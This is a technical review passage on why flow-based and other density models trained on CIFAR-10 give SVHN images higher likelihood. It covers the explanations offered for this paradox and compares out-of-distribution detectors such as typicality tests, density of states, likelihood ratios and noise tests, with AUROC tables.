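Filaments between modes probably don't explain why flows trained on CIFAR-10 rate SVHN's house numbers as more likely. Filaments show up in a model's samples, but these flows do not generate house numbers. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) also trained flows on CelebA and SVHN, and all three gave SVHN the highest likelihood. The gaps between kinds of face in CelebA are presumably not where the gaps between animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 are, so it would be odd if house numbers fell into both.

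There is still a sense in which SVHN lies in the middle of CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them. Let r be the distribution of the outliers, and let G be the matrix of second derivatives of log q at the shared mean. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

E_r[log q] − E_p[log q] ≈ ½ Tr( G (Σ_r − Σ_p) ),

where Σ_r and Σ_p are the covariance matrices. If log q curves downwards, a dataset with less variance gets a higher average likelihood. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* proves that this applies to any Glow that changes volume by the same factor everywhere, whatever its parameters. The researchers trained such a Glow, and it did prefer SVHN. Fading the CIFAR-10 photographs towards grey raised their likelihood as well.

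Contrast probably explains only part of the effect, however. SVHN's pixel variance is only about 18% lower than CIFAR-10's, and a single spherical Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 pixels would give SVHN a higher likelihood by only about 390 bits per image, roughly an eighth of the gap seen with Glow. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, add that the analysis treats the latent likelihood and the volume change as the same for all datasets, although they differ considerably in trained flows.

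### Simpler images need fewer bits

House numbers are also simpler than photographs of animals, with large smooth areas and few details. The effect of simplicity follows from an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. For any outlier distribution r,

E_p[log q] − E_r[log q] = KL(r‖q) − KL(p‖q) + H(r) − H(p),

where H is the entropy, the average number of bits (or nats) that an ideal code would need for a sample. If the right side is negative, the outliers have the higher average likelihood.

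The Glow scores give a rough idea of the size of these terms. A Glow trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN, which is an upper limit on that dataset's entropy, apart from sampling error. When each dataset has its own model, SVHN therefore needs about 3.464 − 2.057 = 1.41 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 model needs 2.389 − 2.057 = 0.33 more bits per dimension for SVHN than the SVHN model does. The reduction from simplicity is about four times as large as the increase from unfamiliarity, so the CIFAR-10 model rates SVHN as more likely than CIFAR-10, by 1.07 bits per dimension. For a model trained on SVHN, simplicity and familiarity both favour SVHN, so the paradox doesn't occur.

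Osada and colleagues tested the effect of simplicity on likelihood using images whose complexity they could control. They averaged random noise over blocks ranging from a single pixel to the whole 32-by-32 image, and blurred CIFAR-10 photographs or added noise to them. They scored these images with five types of flow trained on CIFAR-10. All five mapped simpler images to denser parts of the latent space. In the three types whose volume change can vary from image to image, the volume-change term also contributed more to the likelihood of simpler images. Averaged noise shows no object, so its higher likelihood cannot come from what the image depicts.

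In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) made the outliers more complex by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images, then scored them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA. The AUROC rose steadily as the noise increased and was close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

That threshold is about where one would expect it. The noise has a standard deviation of 2.56 pixel levels out of 256, and no code can store it in fewer than 3.40 bits per dimension on average. Glow uses 3.46 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 photograph. At or above this noise level, even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 could hardly rate the noisy house numbers above its own data. The experiment confirms the arithmetic, but the result would have been the same under every other explanation in this section.

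Kim and Yoon used the idea to build a detector that adds noise to every test image before the flow scores it. The detector adds more noise to images whose features are unlike those of the training data, using features from a separate network trained on ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the outliers, this raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992.

The flow contributes little to that result. The other network's similarity score reaches 0.995 on its own, and a variant in which the flow receives only the noise reaches 0.994. In this variant, the flow just measures the strength of the noise. Kim and Yoon also tried an artificial similarity score that was only moderately informative, with SVHN as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. Their method raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.82, but the plain likelihood achieves 0.997 on that pair.

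### How little probability the paradox requires

Zhang and colleagues argue that sampling from the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce an image of a house number, so a model that assigns high density to such images is in error. In their counting example, moving 1% of the probability mass from a million genuine inputs to 10,000 false ones is enough to rank every false input above every genuine one. This change lowers the mean log-likelihood of genuine data only from −13.8155 to −13.8255 nats.

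More generally, suppose there are N genuine inputs and M false ones, and the false ones share a fraction e of the mass equally. They overtake the genuine inputs when e/M exceeds (1 − e)/N, which means

e > M / (N + M).

With 100 false inputs instead of 10,000, 0.01% of the probability mass is enough for the model to rank every false input above every genuine one. The mean log-likelihood is then −13.8156, and nine out of ten batches of 1,000 samples would contain no false inputs. Someone who checked the model's samples and its likelihood on held-out data would find nothing wrong, even though the model would fail as an out-of-distribution detector.

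This is the entropy identity in another form. The two sets of inputs have entropies log N and log M, and a model can rate each input in the smaller set as more likely even if it gives that set less total probability.

For real images the required mass is far smaller. At a typical house number, the CIFAR-10 model's density is lower than the SVHN model's by 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits over 3,072 dimensions, which is a factor of 10³⁰⁷. If this factor were the same for all house numbers, the CIFAR-10 model would put about 10⁻³⁰⁷ of its mass on them. The factor varies from image to image, so the true share could be much larger, but even then it could be far too small for anyone ever to see a house number among the samples. Removing this mass would improve the likelihood of the training data by an equally negligible amount, so maximum likelihood training does almost nothing to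 remove it.

In terms of the balance identity, the paradox therefore gives almost no information about where most of a model's excess mass has gone. A model could rate house numbers as more likely than its own data whether it has a large excess elsewhere or hardly any excess at all.

Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density, finite training set and finite set of other images, there is a second density that matches the first on every training image and is as high as one likes on the other images. They construct it by keeping the density unchanged in tiny balls around the training images and moving all the remaining mass into tiny balls around the other images. Such a model would give most new images from its own dataset a density of zero, so testing it on held-out images would immediately reveal the problem. The example by Zhang and colleagues is more worrying because it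 passes that test.

### Thin regions with a high density

Counting works for a finite list of inputs. For continuous data, Kamkari and colleagues describe the small volume geometrically, using the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which an image can change while staying in a region of high density. Photographs with a lot of texture have many more such directions than smooth ones.

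They illustrate this with a model in three dimensions that consists of two Gaussians far apart. The main one holds a share 1 − e of the mass and has width σ in two directions and a much smaller width τ in the third. The stray one holds a share e and has width σ in only one direction. The density at the centre of a Gaussian is its share of the mass divided by the product of its widths, up to a constant, so the ratio of the stray peak to the main peak is

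(e / (1 − e)) × (σ / τ).

If the stray Gaussian has 1% of the mass and σ is a thousand times τ, its peak is about ten times as high as the main one. If the outliers are narrow in k directions instead of one, the relative height of their peak scales with (σ/τ)^k. With σ only ten times τ and 300 narrow directions, the two peaks are roughly equal in height when the outliers' share is 10⁻³⁰⁰, so the tiny share estimated for SVHN is less surprising.

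The resulting detector accepts an image only if its likelihood and its estimated local dimension are each above a threshold. For a flow, the estimate is the number of directions that the map from noise to images stretches by more than a small cut-off, which Kamkari and colleagues set using the training data. For a diffusion model, the estimate comes from the directions in which the score function points near the image. Their comparison includes an older method that adds the length of the compressed image file to the log-likelihood to remove the advantage of simple images. The table shows the AUROC.

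| Training data / outliers | Flow, likelihood | Flow, likelihood plus file size | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

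The file-size correction worsens detection on the last pair of datasets, where the plain likelihood already worked, but using two thresholds does not. However, the published AUROC somewhat overstates how well two thresholds would work in practice. Many pairs of thresholds produce the same false-alarm rate, and the AUROC uses the best pair for each rate. An operator with no outliers to test them on would not know which pair is best. Faces also remain hard to tell from CIFAR-10 photographs, perhaps because they are not much simpler.

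### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

A model can assign high density to house numbers because they occupy a small volume, but it could have assigned that density to countless other small regions instead. Kirichenko and colleagues examined the internal workings of flow models to find out why they assign it to simple images.

Each layer of a Real NVP or Glow model leaves some pixel values unchanged and uses them to compute a shift and a scale for the others. When the layer turns an image into noise, a large scale raises the likelihood. But it also magnifies whatever remains after the shift, and large remainders are less likely under the Gaussian base. The layer can therefore use a large scale only where it accurately predicts the values it changes.

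In the usual arrangement, hidden and visible pixels alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, so the colour of a hidden pixel's neighbours is a good guess for its own. This rule works for clothes and even better for digits on a plain background, although the flow has never seen digits.

Kirichenko and colleagues then made the rule harder to use. When a layer had to predict the bottom half of an image from the top half, the flow learned to get around this restriction by encoding information about one half in the other in an early layer and decoding it in a later one. Fashion-MNIST got a higher average likelihood than MNIST when they used a sequence of masks that made this encoding more difficult, or when they put a narrow bottleneck in the networks that compute the shift and the scale. Narrowing the bottleneck lowered the likelihood of MNIST and left that of Fashion-MNIST about the same.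 On CelebA the changes helped less, and with the bottleneck SVHN still had a slightly higher likelihood.

A more drastic change is to replace the pixels with features from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Flows trained on the features of CelebA or SVHN detected the other datasets almost perfectly. A flow trained on the features of CIFAR-10 detected SVHN with an AUROC of 73%, which is much better than with pixels but not reliable.

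Osada and colleagues object that PixelCNN shows the paradox too, so the architecture of flows cannot be the only cause. This is a fair objection to an explanation based on masks and coupling layers. It is a weaker objection to the broader idea that the paradox comes from predicting pixels from others nearby, since PixelCNN does this too.

### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations are compatible. The counting argument shows that a good generator can have the problem, entropy and local dimension show which datasets can cause it, and local prediction explains why training produces it in practice.

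They differ about what happens when the architecture changes and the data stay the same. The entropies of Fashion-MNIST and MNIST do not depend on the model, so if the entropy gap were enough to cause the paradox, a bottleneck could not have reversed the ranking. A comparison across papers also suggests that the architecture matters. Kamkari and colleagues' flow has an AUROC of 0.073 on this pair, while the residual flow in Kim and Yoon's experiments has 0.880. However, Kim and Yoon also enlarged the images and copied them into three colour channels, so the difference may not come from the architecture alone.

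A thought experiment leads to the same conclusion. A dataset of ten fixed images of random noise has very low entropy, since 3.3 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Yet a flow trained on photographs would give all ten a very low likelihood, because no pixel helps to predict the next. The likelihood depends on how well the model can predict each individual image, and the entropy of the dataset is only a stand-in for that.

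Kirichenko and colleagues successfully trained flows to give one dataset a high likelihood and another a low one. Zhang and colleagues repeated this with a version of PixelCNN and found that the likelihood of the training data can stay high. These architectures can therefore represent models without the paradox, but ordinary training does not produce them.

The only real dispute is between Kamkari and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, over whether a poor fit causes the higher likelihoods. Both teams assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap, but Kamkari and colleagues reject a poor fit as the cause because the outliers also get higher likelihoods than the images the model itself generates. The counting example has the same property, since 99% of the model's samples are genuine inputs and each of them is less probable than any false one. That model is very accurate in terms of mass but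 very wrong in its density on a small region, so the two teams seem to mean different things by a poor fit.

Whether the model is wrong about house numbers depends on the true data distribution p, and Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test their assumption that the two datasets do not overlap. If p gave house numbers a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁷, no collection of photographs could reveal it. The dispute about typical sets depends on the same question, and answering it requires data whose density is known.

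### Normalized image densities since 2025

The early experiments used models that are weak by current standards, and better density models might be less biased toward simple images. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network that returns the log-density of an image directly. The score function gives only the slope of the log-density, so training on it alone would not determine the relative heights of two modes with no data between them. They therefore also trained the network on how the log-density changes as noise blurs the modes together, which fixes their relative heights.

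On 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet photographs, the network achieves likelihoods about as good as those of the best models. To check its log-densities for individual images, Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the data. When each was trained on 100,000 images, the two gave nearly the same log-density to every image. High-density images, which are the simple ones, required the most training data before their log-densities matched.

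The bias toward simple images has not weakened. The images with the highest density show a small object on a blank background, those with the lowest are full of fine texture, and a plain grey image scores higher than nearly all photographs. Within the greyscale ImageNet test set, the highest and lowest densities differ by a factor of about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰, or 11.4 bits per dimension, whereas the average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under Glow was 1.1 bits per dimension. A likelihood threshold therefore separates blank backgrounds from foliage much more readily than it separates one dataset from another.

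Low-density images appear in the test set only because there are so many possible ones, and their greater volume must almost exactly offset their lower density. Guth and colleagues also found that high-density images have lower-dimensional neighbourhoods, which supports Kamkari and colleagues' explanation with a different model and a different way of measuring dimension. However, the dimension depends heavily on the scale of measurement, so an image does not have a single correct value.

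Their results also complicate the picture of modes separated by low-density gaps. A blend of two photographs usually has a higher density than the photographs themselves. Lowering the contrast of an image raises its density, so one can fade any photograph to plain grey and then fade in any other without crossing a region of low density. This makes it hard to distinguish images that lie between the data from images that are simpler than the data.

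Agreement between two networks does not prove that either is right, because both could share the same bias, as Guth and colleagues point out. The five Glow models from 2018 also agreed with each other about SVHN. In addition, the comparison of the two networks covers photographs from ImageNet, not outliers.

*Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) compares whole datasets by scoring synthetic images with a density model of greyscale ImageNet photographs, then comparing the mean and spread of the scores with those of ImageNet. Scores that are too high count as a mismatch, just like scores that are too low, so the comparison does not favour overly simple images. But a dataset can match ImageNet's mean and spread and still look nothing like it.

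### Why tables of data rarely show the paradox

If simple outliers and strong correlations between neighbouring values cause the paradox, it should be less common in tabular data, such as medical or financial records. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) tests this on all 47 tabular datasets of a standard benchmark. They trained a simple flow on half of the normal records and used its likelihood to find the anomalies among the remaining records.

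The flow had an average AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the best of the 13 other methods. The flow scored below 0.5 on only one dataset, measurements of yeast proteins, where it scored 0.465 and 8 of the other methods were also below 0.5.

Kim and colleagues also propose a formal definition, under which the paradox occurs only if most other methods beat the flow and all of those do so by a clear margin. None of the 47 datasets meets this definition, but it is lenient to the flow, because a single narrow win by another method rules out the paradox. The fact that the flow scored below 0.5 on only one of the 47 datasets is better evidence.

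One reason they give is that most of these tables have fewer than 100 columns, compared with the 3,072 values of a small colour image. Suppose that each of d independent values favours the outlier by 0.05 standard deviations on average. The total advantage grows in proportion to d, but the random variation grows only in proportion to √d, so the AUROC is approximately Φ(−0.05√d). That is 0.39 for 30 values and 0.003 for 3,072.

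Kim and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by reducing images to a limited number of roughly independent components and training a flow on them.

| Training data / outliers | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |

CIFAR-100 is a sister dataset of CIFAR-10 with more classes. With fewer components, every AUROC moves towards 0.5, whether it started above or below. Even with 30 components, the flow assigns higher likelihood to the house numbers. The number of dimensions therefore amplifies an existing difference in likelihood but does not determine which dataset the model rates as more likely.

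The other reason is that the columns of a table are less strongly related than neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues measure this by dividing a dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension by its number of columns or pixel values. The ratio is 0.004 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for SVHN, but about 0.4 to 0.8 for the four tables they list as examples.

This ratio does not fully explain the flow's results. The flow also does well on most of the benchmark's image datasets, which are supplied as features from a trained network. The CIFAR-10 features have an estimated intrinsic dimension of 23 out of 512, a ratio of 0.045, which is much closer to the ratio for raw pixels than to the ratio for the tables. The kind of anomaly may matter as much. Faulty or fraudulent records are often more varied than normal ones, and when they are, the entropy difference helps the detector, as it does for a model trained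 on SVHN.

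## Exact densities that still fail to flag outliers

The failures described so far mostly involved fitted densities, so a better fit might have prevented them. If q equals p exactly and the outliers lie outside the support of p, every outlier has zero density and every genuine input has positive density, so the AUROC is 1. But if p gives the outliers even a tiny total probability and concentrates it in a small enough region, a likelihood threshold can fail as badly as before, even though q is exact. Researchers disagree about which case applies to CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and some doubt that density is a sensible measure of how unusual an input is.

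### Density depends on the coordinates

Density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on how the data are represented. Suppose the natural logarithm of people's income follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. On the logarithmic scale, the density at the median is 1.65 times the density at 37% of the median. In dollars, the lower income has 1.65 times the density of the median. Two analysts using exact densities, one on each scale, would therefore disagree about which income is more unusual.

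*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows that even exact densities can fail to flag outliers. The formula for the density of a flow applies to data as well as noise, so if x has density p(x), an invertible map f gives the point f(x) the density p(x) / |det J(x)|, where J is the Jacobian of f.

A standard Gaussian variable becomes uniform when it passes through its own cumulative distribution function Φ, which gives the share of the distribution below each value. The slope of Φ at x is the Gaussian density at x, so the change-of-variables formula divides the density by itself and gives 1 everywhere. An x of 0 becomes 0.5 and an x of 5 becomes 0.9999997. The first point originally had about 270,000 times the density of the second, but after the transformation their densities are equal and no density threshold can separate them. The same method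 works in many dimensions if each coordinate passes through its cumulative distribution function given the coordinates before it.

Other maps can make the new density equal to any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, by stretching a single coordinate by the factor p(x)/s(x). Even the exact reverse of the original ranking is therefore the correct density ranking in some coordinate system.

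Requiring the data to follow a standard Gaussian in the new coordinates does not help. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that leaves the Gaussian as a whole unchanged but swaps a point near the centre with a point in the tail. They first spread the data evenly over a cube, then rotate a region around the midpoint of the two points by half a turn, with the angle fading to zero at the region's edge, and finally undo the first step. The rotation preserves volume, so evenly spread data stay evenly spread. A flow's Gaussian latent distribution therefore does not by itself determine which images lie near its centre.

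Their most concrete example uses pixel colours. Most of the pixels are random shades of black, spread evenly over a cube of colours with a volume of 1,000. About one pixel in a thousand is white and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, each drawn from a cube with a volume of 1. A person would see the white pixels as the anomalies. But white and black both have a density of about 0.001, so a detector with the exact density flags only the dark grey, at 0.0001. This result can be defended, since any single shade of black is as rare as white. White stands out only if all the shades of black are counted as one colour, and the density doesn't group them that way.

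Le Lan and Dinh argue that with unlimited data a detector should give the same result in any coordinates, as a perfect classifier would. The maps in their proofs are contrived, but pixel values are not a neutral choice, because they depend on how the camera's makers tuned its sensor and how the image was later processed and shrunk. The theorems leave open the possibility that densities over pixels can flag outliers, but they show that any such success depends partly on the coordinates.

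### Outliers outside the support

A change of coordinates f cannot move a point into the support, because if p(x) is zero, the density at f(x) is zero too. Zhang and colleagues make this point in reply to Le Lan and Dinh, whose theorems assume that p is positive everywhere. If images of house numbers lie outside the support of CIFAR-10, an exact density detects them perfectly in any coordinates.

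Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images makes p positive everywhere. This is true and removes the guarantee, but only an extreme map could then reverse the ranking. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and every house number differs from every noise-free photograph by at least 0.1 per value (root mean square). The log density of the noise at a house number is then at least 3,072 × 0.1² / (2 × 0.01²), or about 154,000 nats, below its peak. At a typical noisy photograph, it is only a few thousand nats below the peak. To make up a difference of 150,000 nats, a map would have to shrink the space around the house number, relative to the space around the photographs, by a factor of about 10²¹ in each of the 3,072 directions.

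The reply is weaker when the outliers resemble things that do occur in the data, such as a rare disease among a hospital's ordinary scans. Le Lan and Dinh point out that people often define anomalies as the rarest part of the data, which puts them inside the support.

### The typical set of a high-dimensional Gaussian

A high-dimensional Gaussian is the standard example of an exact density that is highest where samples almost never fall. With 3,072 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, the density peaks at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 (√3072) from it, with a standard deviation of 0.7, because there is so little volume closer in. The log-density at the centre is 1,536 nats, or 39 standard deviations, above that of an average sample. A detector that used the exact density would therefore rate the centre as more normal than any genuine sample.

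The typical set contains the inputs whose log-density is close to the average, so that

| −log p(x) − H(p) | ≤ ε,

where H is the entropy and ε is a small tolerance. For the Gaussian, this set is a thin shell with a radius of about 55. In information theory, the definition applies to a long sequence of independent draws and uses their average log-density. A single input with many independent coordinates behaves like such a sequence.

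Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that the same effect explains the likelihood paradox. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST gives an all-black image the highest density of any image they tried, yet never generates one, and a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers. They wrote about the typical set of the model q, but others, including Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, later applied the idea to the data distribution p. Only the version about p implies that an exact density would fail to flag outliers.

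Wang and colleagues found that the failure does not require a deep network. A plain Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 photographs detects SVHN images as outliers with an AUROC of only 0.02. But a Gaussian describes photographs poorly, so this result provides little evidence about the true density p.

In another experiment, they trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true source of the data, which gave them a lower bound on the true log-density. They made outliers by setting half of the autoencoder's random code to zero. As with the centre of the Gaussian, the true density of these outliers was mostly higher than that of ordinary samples. They then trained two other models on 80,000 samples. Both assigned the outliers higher density on average, but in one of them, an energy-based model (which learns a density up to an unknown constant), the densities of the two groups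 overlapped far more than they should have. A model that ranks outliers lower than another model does may therefore be the less accurate of the two.

It is less clear that photographs have a thin typical set. Wang and colleagues note that theorems guarantee one only for special families of distributions, none of which include real images. Guth and colleagues computed densities for ImageNet photographs that differ by a factor of up to 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰, so a typical set containing them all would have to be very thick.

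### Objections to the typical set

Zhang and colleagues reject the typical set as an explanation of the paradox. If house numbers have a high density under p, they lie inside its support, and one of the paper's theorems then implies that no detector can separate the two datasets perfectly. But the theorem still allows a nearly perfect detector. For outliers with distribution r, the lowest possible sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate is 1 − TV(p, r), which is at most the probability that p gives to the region containing the outliers. If that probability were near 10⁻³⁰⁷, the rough figure for house numbers under Glow, the best detector would never make a mistake in practice.

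They also argue that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. In a sequence of 100 independent bits, each with a 75% chance of being 1, the most probable outcome is all ones. It is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones, but there are 2.4 × 10²³ sequences with 75 ones, so the typical set consists of sequences like these and leaves out the all-ones sequence. Replacing one of them with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, yet an ordinary sequence now counts as an outlier. Small size and high probability are therefore not enough to justify using the typical set. That also requires an expectation about the outliers, such as that they are simpler than the data.

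When the data distribution p and the outlier distribution r have overlapping supports, a worse model of the data can be a better outlier detector. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ratio p(x)/r(x) is the best score for telling samples of p from samples of r. A model whose density is proportional to this ratio is wrong about the data but detects outliers from r at least as well as p does.

Zhang and colleagues found that a less accurate density model could detect outliers slightly better than the exact density. They used a published Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as the data distribution, so its density was exact by definition, and briefly trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 images drawn from it. The smaller model averaged 3.67 bits per dimension on new samples, compared with 3.45 for the exact density. With CelebA faces as the outliers, however, its AUROC was 0.98, against 0.96 for the exact density.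 The difference is small and comes from one pair of datasets. The faces were also real photographs, while the inliers were generated by a model, so both detectors may have partly picked up the difference between real and generated images.

Glows trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. If such a Glow is the data distribution, as in this set-up, its exact density should be higher for house numbers than for most images drawn from it. So an exact density can fail to flag outliers even when the images are realistic, at least if a neural network generates them. Whether it also fails for the camera images in CIFAR-10 still depends on whether p gives house numbers any probability.

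### No score detects every kind of outlier

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no test on single inputs works against all outlier distributions, even with exact knowledge of p. A detector reduces each input to a score, and many inputs share the same score. Moving probability among inputs with equal scores can therefore produce a distribution r that differs from p but has the same distribution of scores. Every threshold then flags outliers from r and genuine inputs from p at the same rate, so the AUROC is 0.5.

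A standard Gaussian in the plane, whose density depends only on the distance from the centre, illustrates the proof. One set of outliers comes from flipping points so that they all land in the upper-right or lower-left quarter. Another comes from moving every point onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. In both cases the distances, and so the densities the Gaussian assigns, have the same distribution as before. A typicality score fails too, because it is a function of the density.

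A detector designed for these particular outliers would do better. By checking the quarter, it would reach an AUROC of 0.75 on the flipped points, and it would reach 1 on the line. The line lies inside the support of p, but a genuine sample has zero probability of landing exactly on it. So the theorem about overlapping supports needs the further condition that p gives positive probability to the places where the outliers fall.

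The proof shows that a comparison of scores means little until someone specifies which outliers matter. Because the outliers are chosen after the detector, it does not show that any outlier of practical interest is undetectable.

Detectors based on classifiers have a similar problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these detectors measure something other than whether an input comes from a different distribution. Some flag inputs whose internal features are far from those of the training data, and others flag inputs whose label is uncertain. A classifier trained on cats, aeroplanes and trucks does not need to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Li and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.537 when they used such a classifier's features to detect dogs.

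Li and colleagues also searched the features of several ImageNet classifiers for the directions that best separated each set of outliers. Keeping only the best directions for one set raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but those directions worked worse on other sets, as one would expect from the impossibility proof. They extend their criticism to generative models, and the argument carries over easily, since a low density means only that an input is improbable per unit of volume. They do not think the task is inherently hard, because a dog is obviously not a truck. But this is obvious only to someone who already knows which differences matter, and a model trained only on trucks and cars lacks that information.

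### Typicality scores and density of states

The test by Nalisnick and colleagues compares the average log-likelihood of a batch of inputs with that of the training data. It flags the batch if the two differ in either direction by more than a threshold, which is set by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out data. For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches. Larger batches are easier to flag because averaging M inputs reduces the random variation by a factor of √M.

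The test can detect outliers only if their average likelihood differs from that of the training data. A Glow trained on CelebA gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same average likelihood as faces, so no batch size would have made the test reliable. With the model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100.

Zhang and colleagues interpret such scores as a correction for models that give outliers too much density. Wang and colleagues take the success of a related test as a sign that the models may be well calibrated. The results are consistent with both interpretations, because a two-sided threshold catches outliers whether the model overestimates their density or their density really is high.

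*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) combines several statistics. The name comes from physics, where the density of states is the number of configurations with a given energy. For a Glow model, the method computes an image's log-likelihood and the two terms that add up to it, which are the log-density of the latent vector and the logarithm of the volume change. It then estimates how common each of the three values is among the training images and adds the logarithms of these estimates. The table gives the AUROC for single images.

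| Training data / outliers | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 |

The method can distinguish CelebA from CIFAR-10 because the two terms differ between the datasets even though their sums are similar. Adding the logarithms assumes that the three statistics are independent, but they cannot be, because one is the sum of the other two. A variant without this assumption raises the AUROC for that pair to 0.949.

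Le Lan and Dinh's swap within a Gaussian implies that two flows can assign the same density to every image but divide it differently between the latent vector and the volume change. So an exact q would not determine how well this detector works.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio divides an input's density under the main model by its density under a background model, which explicitly represents the expected outliers. The ratio does not depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same Jacobian determinant. A plain density threshold is the special case of a uniform background, so it also assumes a distribution for the outliers, but one that changes with the coordinates.

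The likelihood ratio is also the only score whose purpose does not depend on an error in q. If q equals p and the background equals the true r, no other score has a higher AUROC. Zhang and Wischik therefore argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the ratio is a principled method, not merely a repair for faulty likelihoods.

A badly chosen background gives poor results. Morningstar and colleagues tried a background model trained on images with randomly altered pixels. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC stayed at 0.064, the same as with the likelihood alone, and for CelebA against CIFAR-10 it fell from 0.404 to 0.323. They used Glow and suggest that the method may suit autoregressive models better. Backgrounds based on file compression, which belong to the complexity corrections, also give poor results when the outliers are not simpler than the data.

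### Looking for patterns in the noise

Running a flow backwards turns an image into noise, which should look like a sample from a standard Gaussian. The simplest check is whether the length of the noise vector is close to √d in d dimensions. Nalisnick and colleagues found that this check flagged only 35% of batches of 25 house-number images. A vector can have the right length and still contain an obvious pattern, such as two values repeated throughout.

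Wang and colleagues detect outliers by testing whether an autoregressive model's errors in predicting pixel values are correlated from one row to another. If the predictions are the exact conditional means, the errors for in-distribution images have no such correlation. The test needs accurate conditional means but not an accurate density. For PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for detecting SVHN images from 0.16 to 0.83.

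A linear predictor reached 0.95. It cannot recognise objects, so the standard benchmarks must depend largely on texture. When Wang and colleagues chose outliers from CIFAR-100 that showed different kinds of object in a similar style, the scores for both versions of the test dropped to about 0.6. Only versions applied to the reconstruction errors of a variational autoencoder did well, scoring 0.80 and 0.84.

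*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) presents a newer method that uses flow matching. It runs the flow backwards to turn an image into a noise vector, then treats the vector's coordinates as thousands of separate draws from a standard Gaussian. One statistic measures whether their values follow the bell curve. Another measures how uneven their power spectrum is, which reveals repeating patterns. The method compares each statistic with its values on held-out genuine images and uses the more anomalous result. Because the comparison uses real data, the false-alarm rate stays under control even if the flow is inaccurate.

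| Training data / outliers | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |

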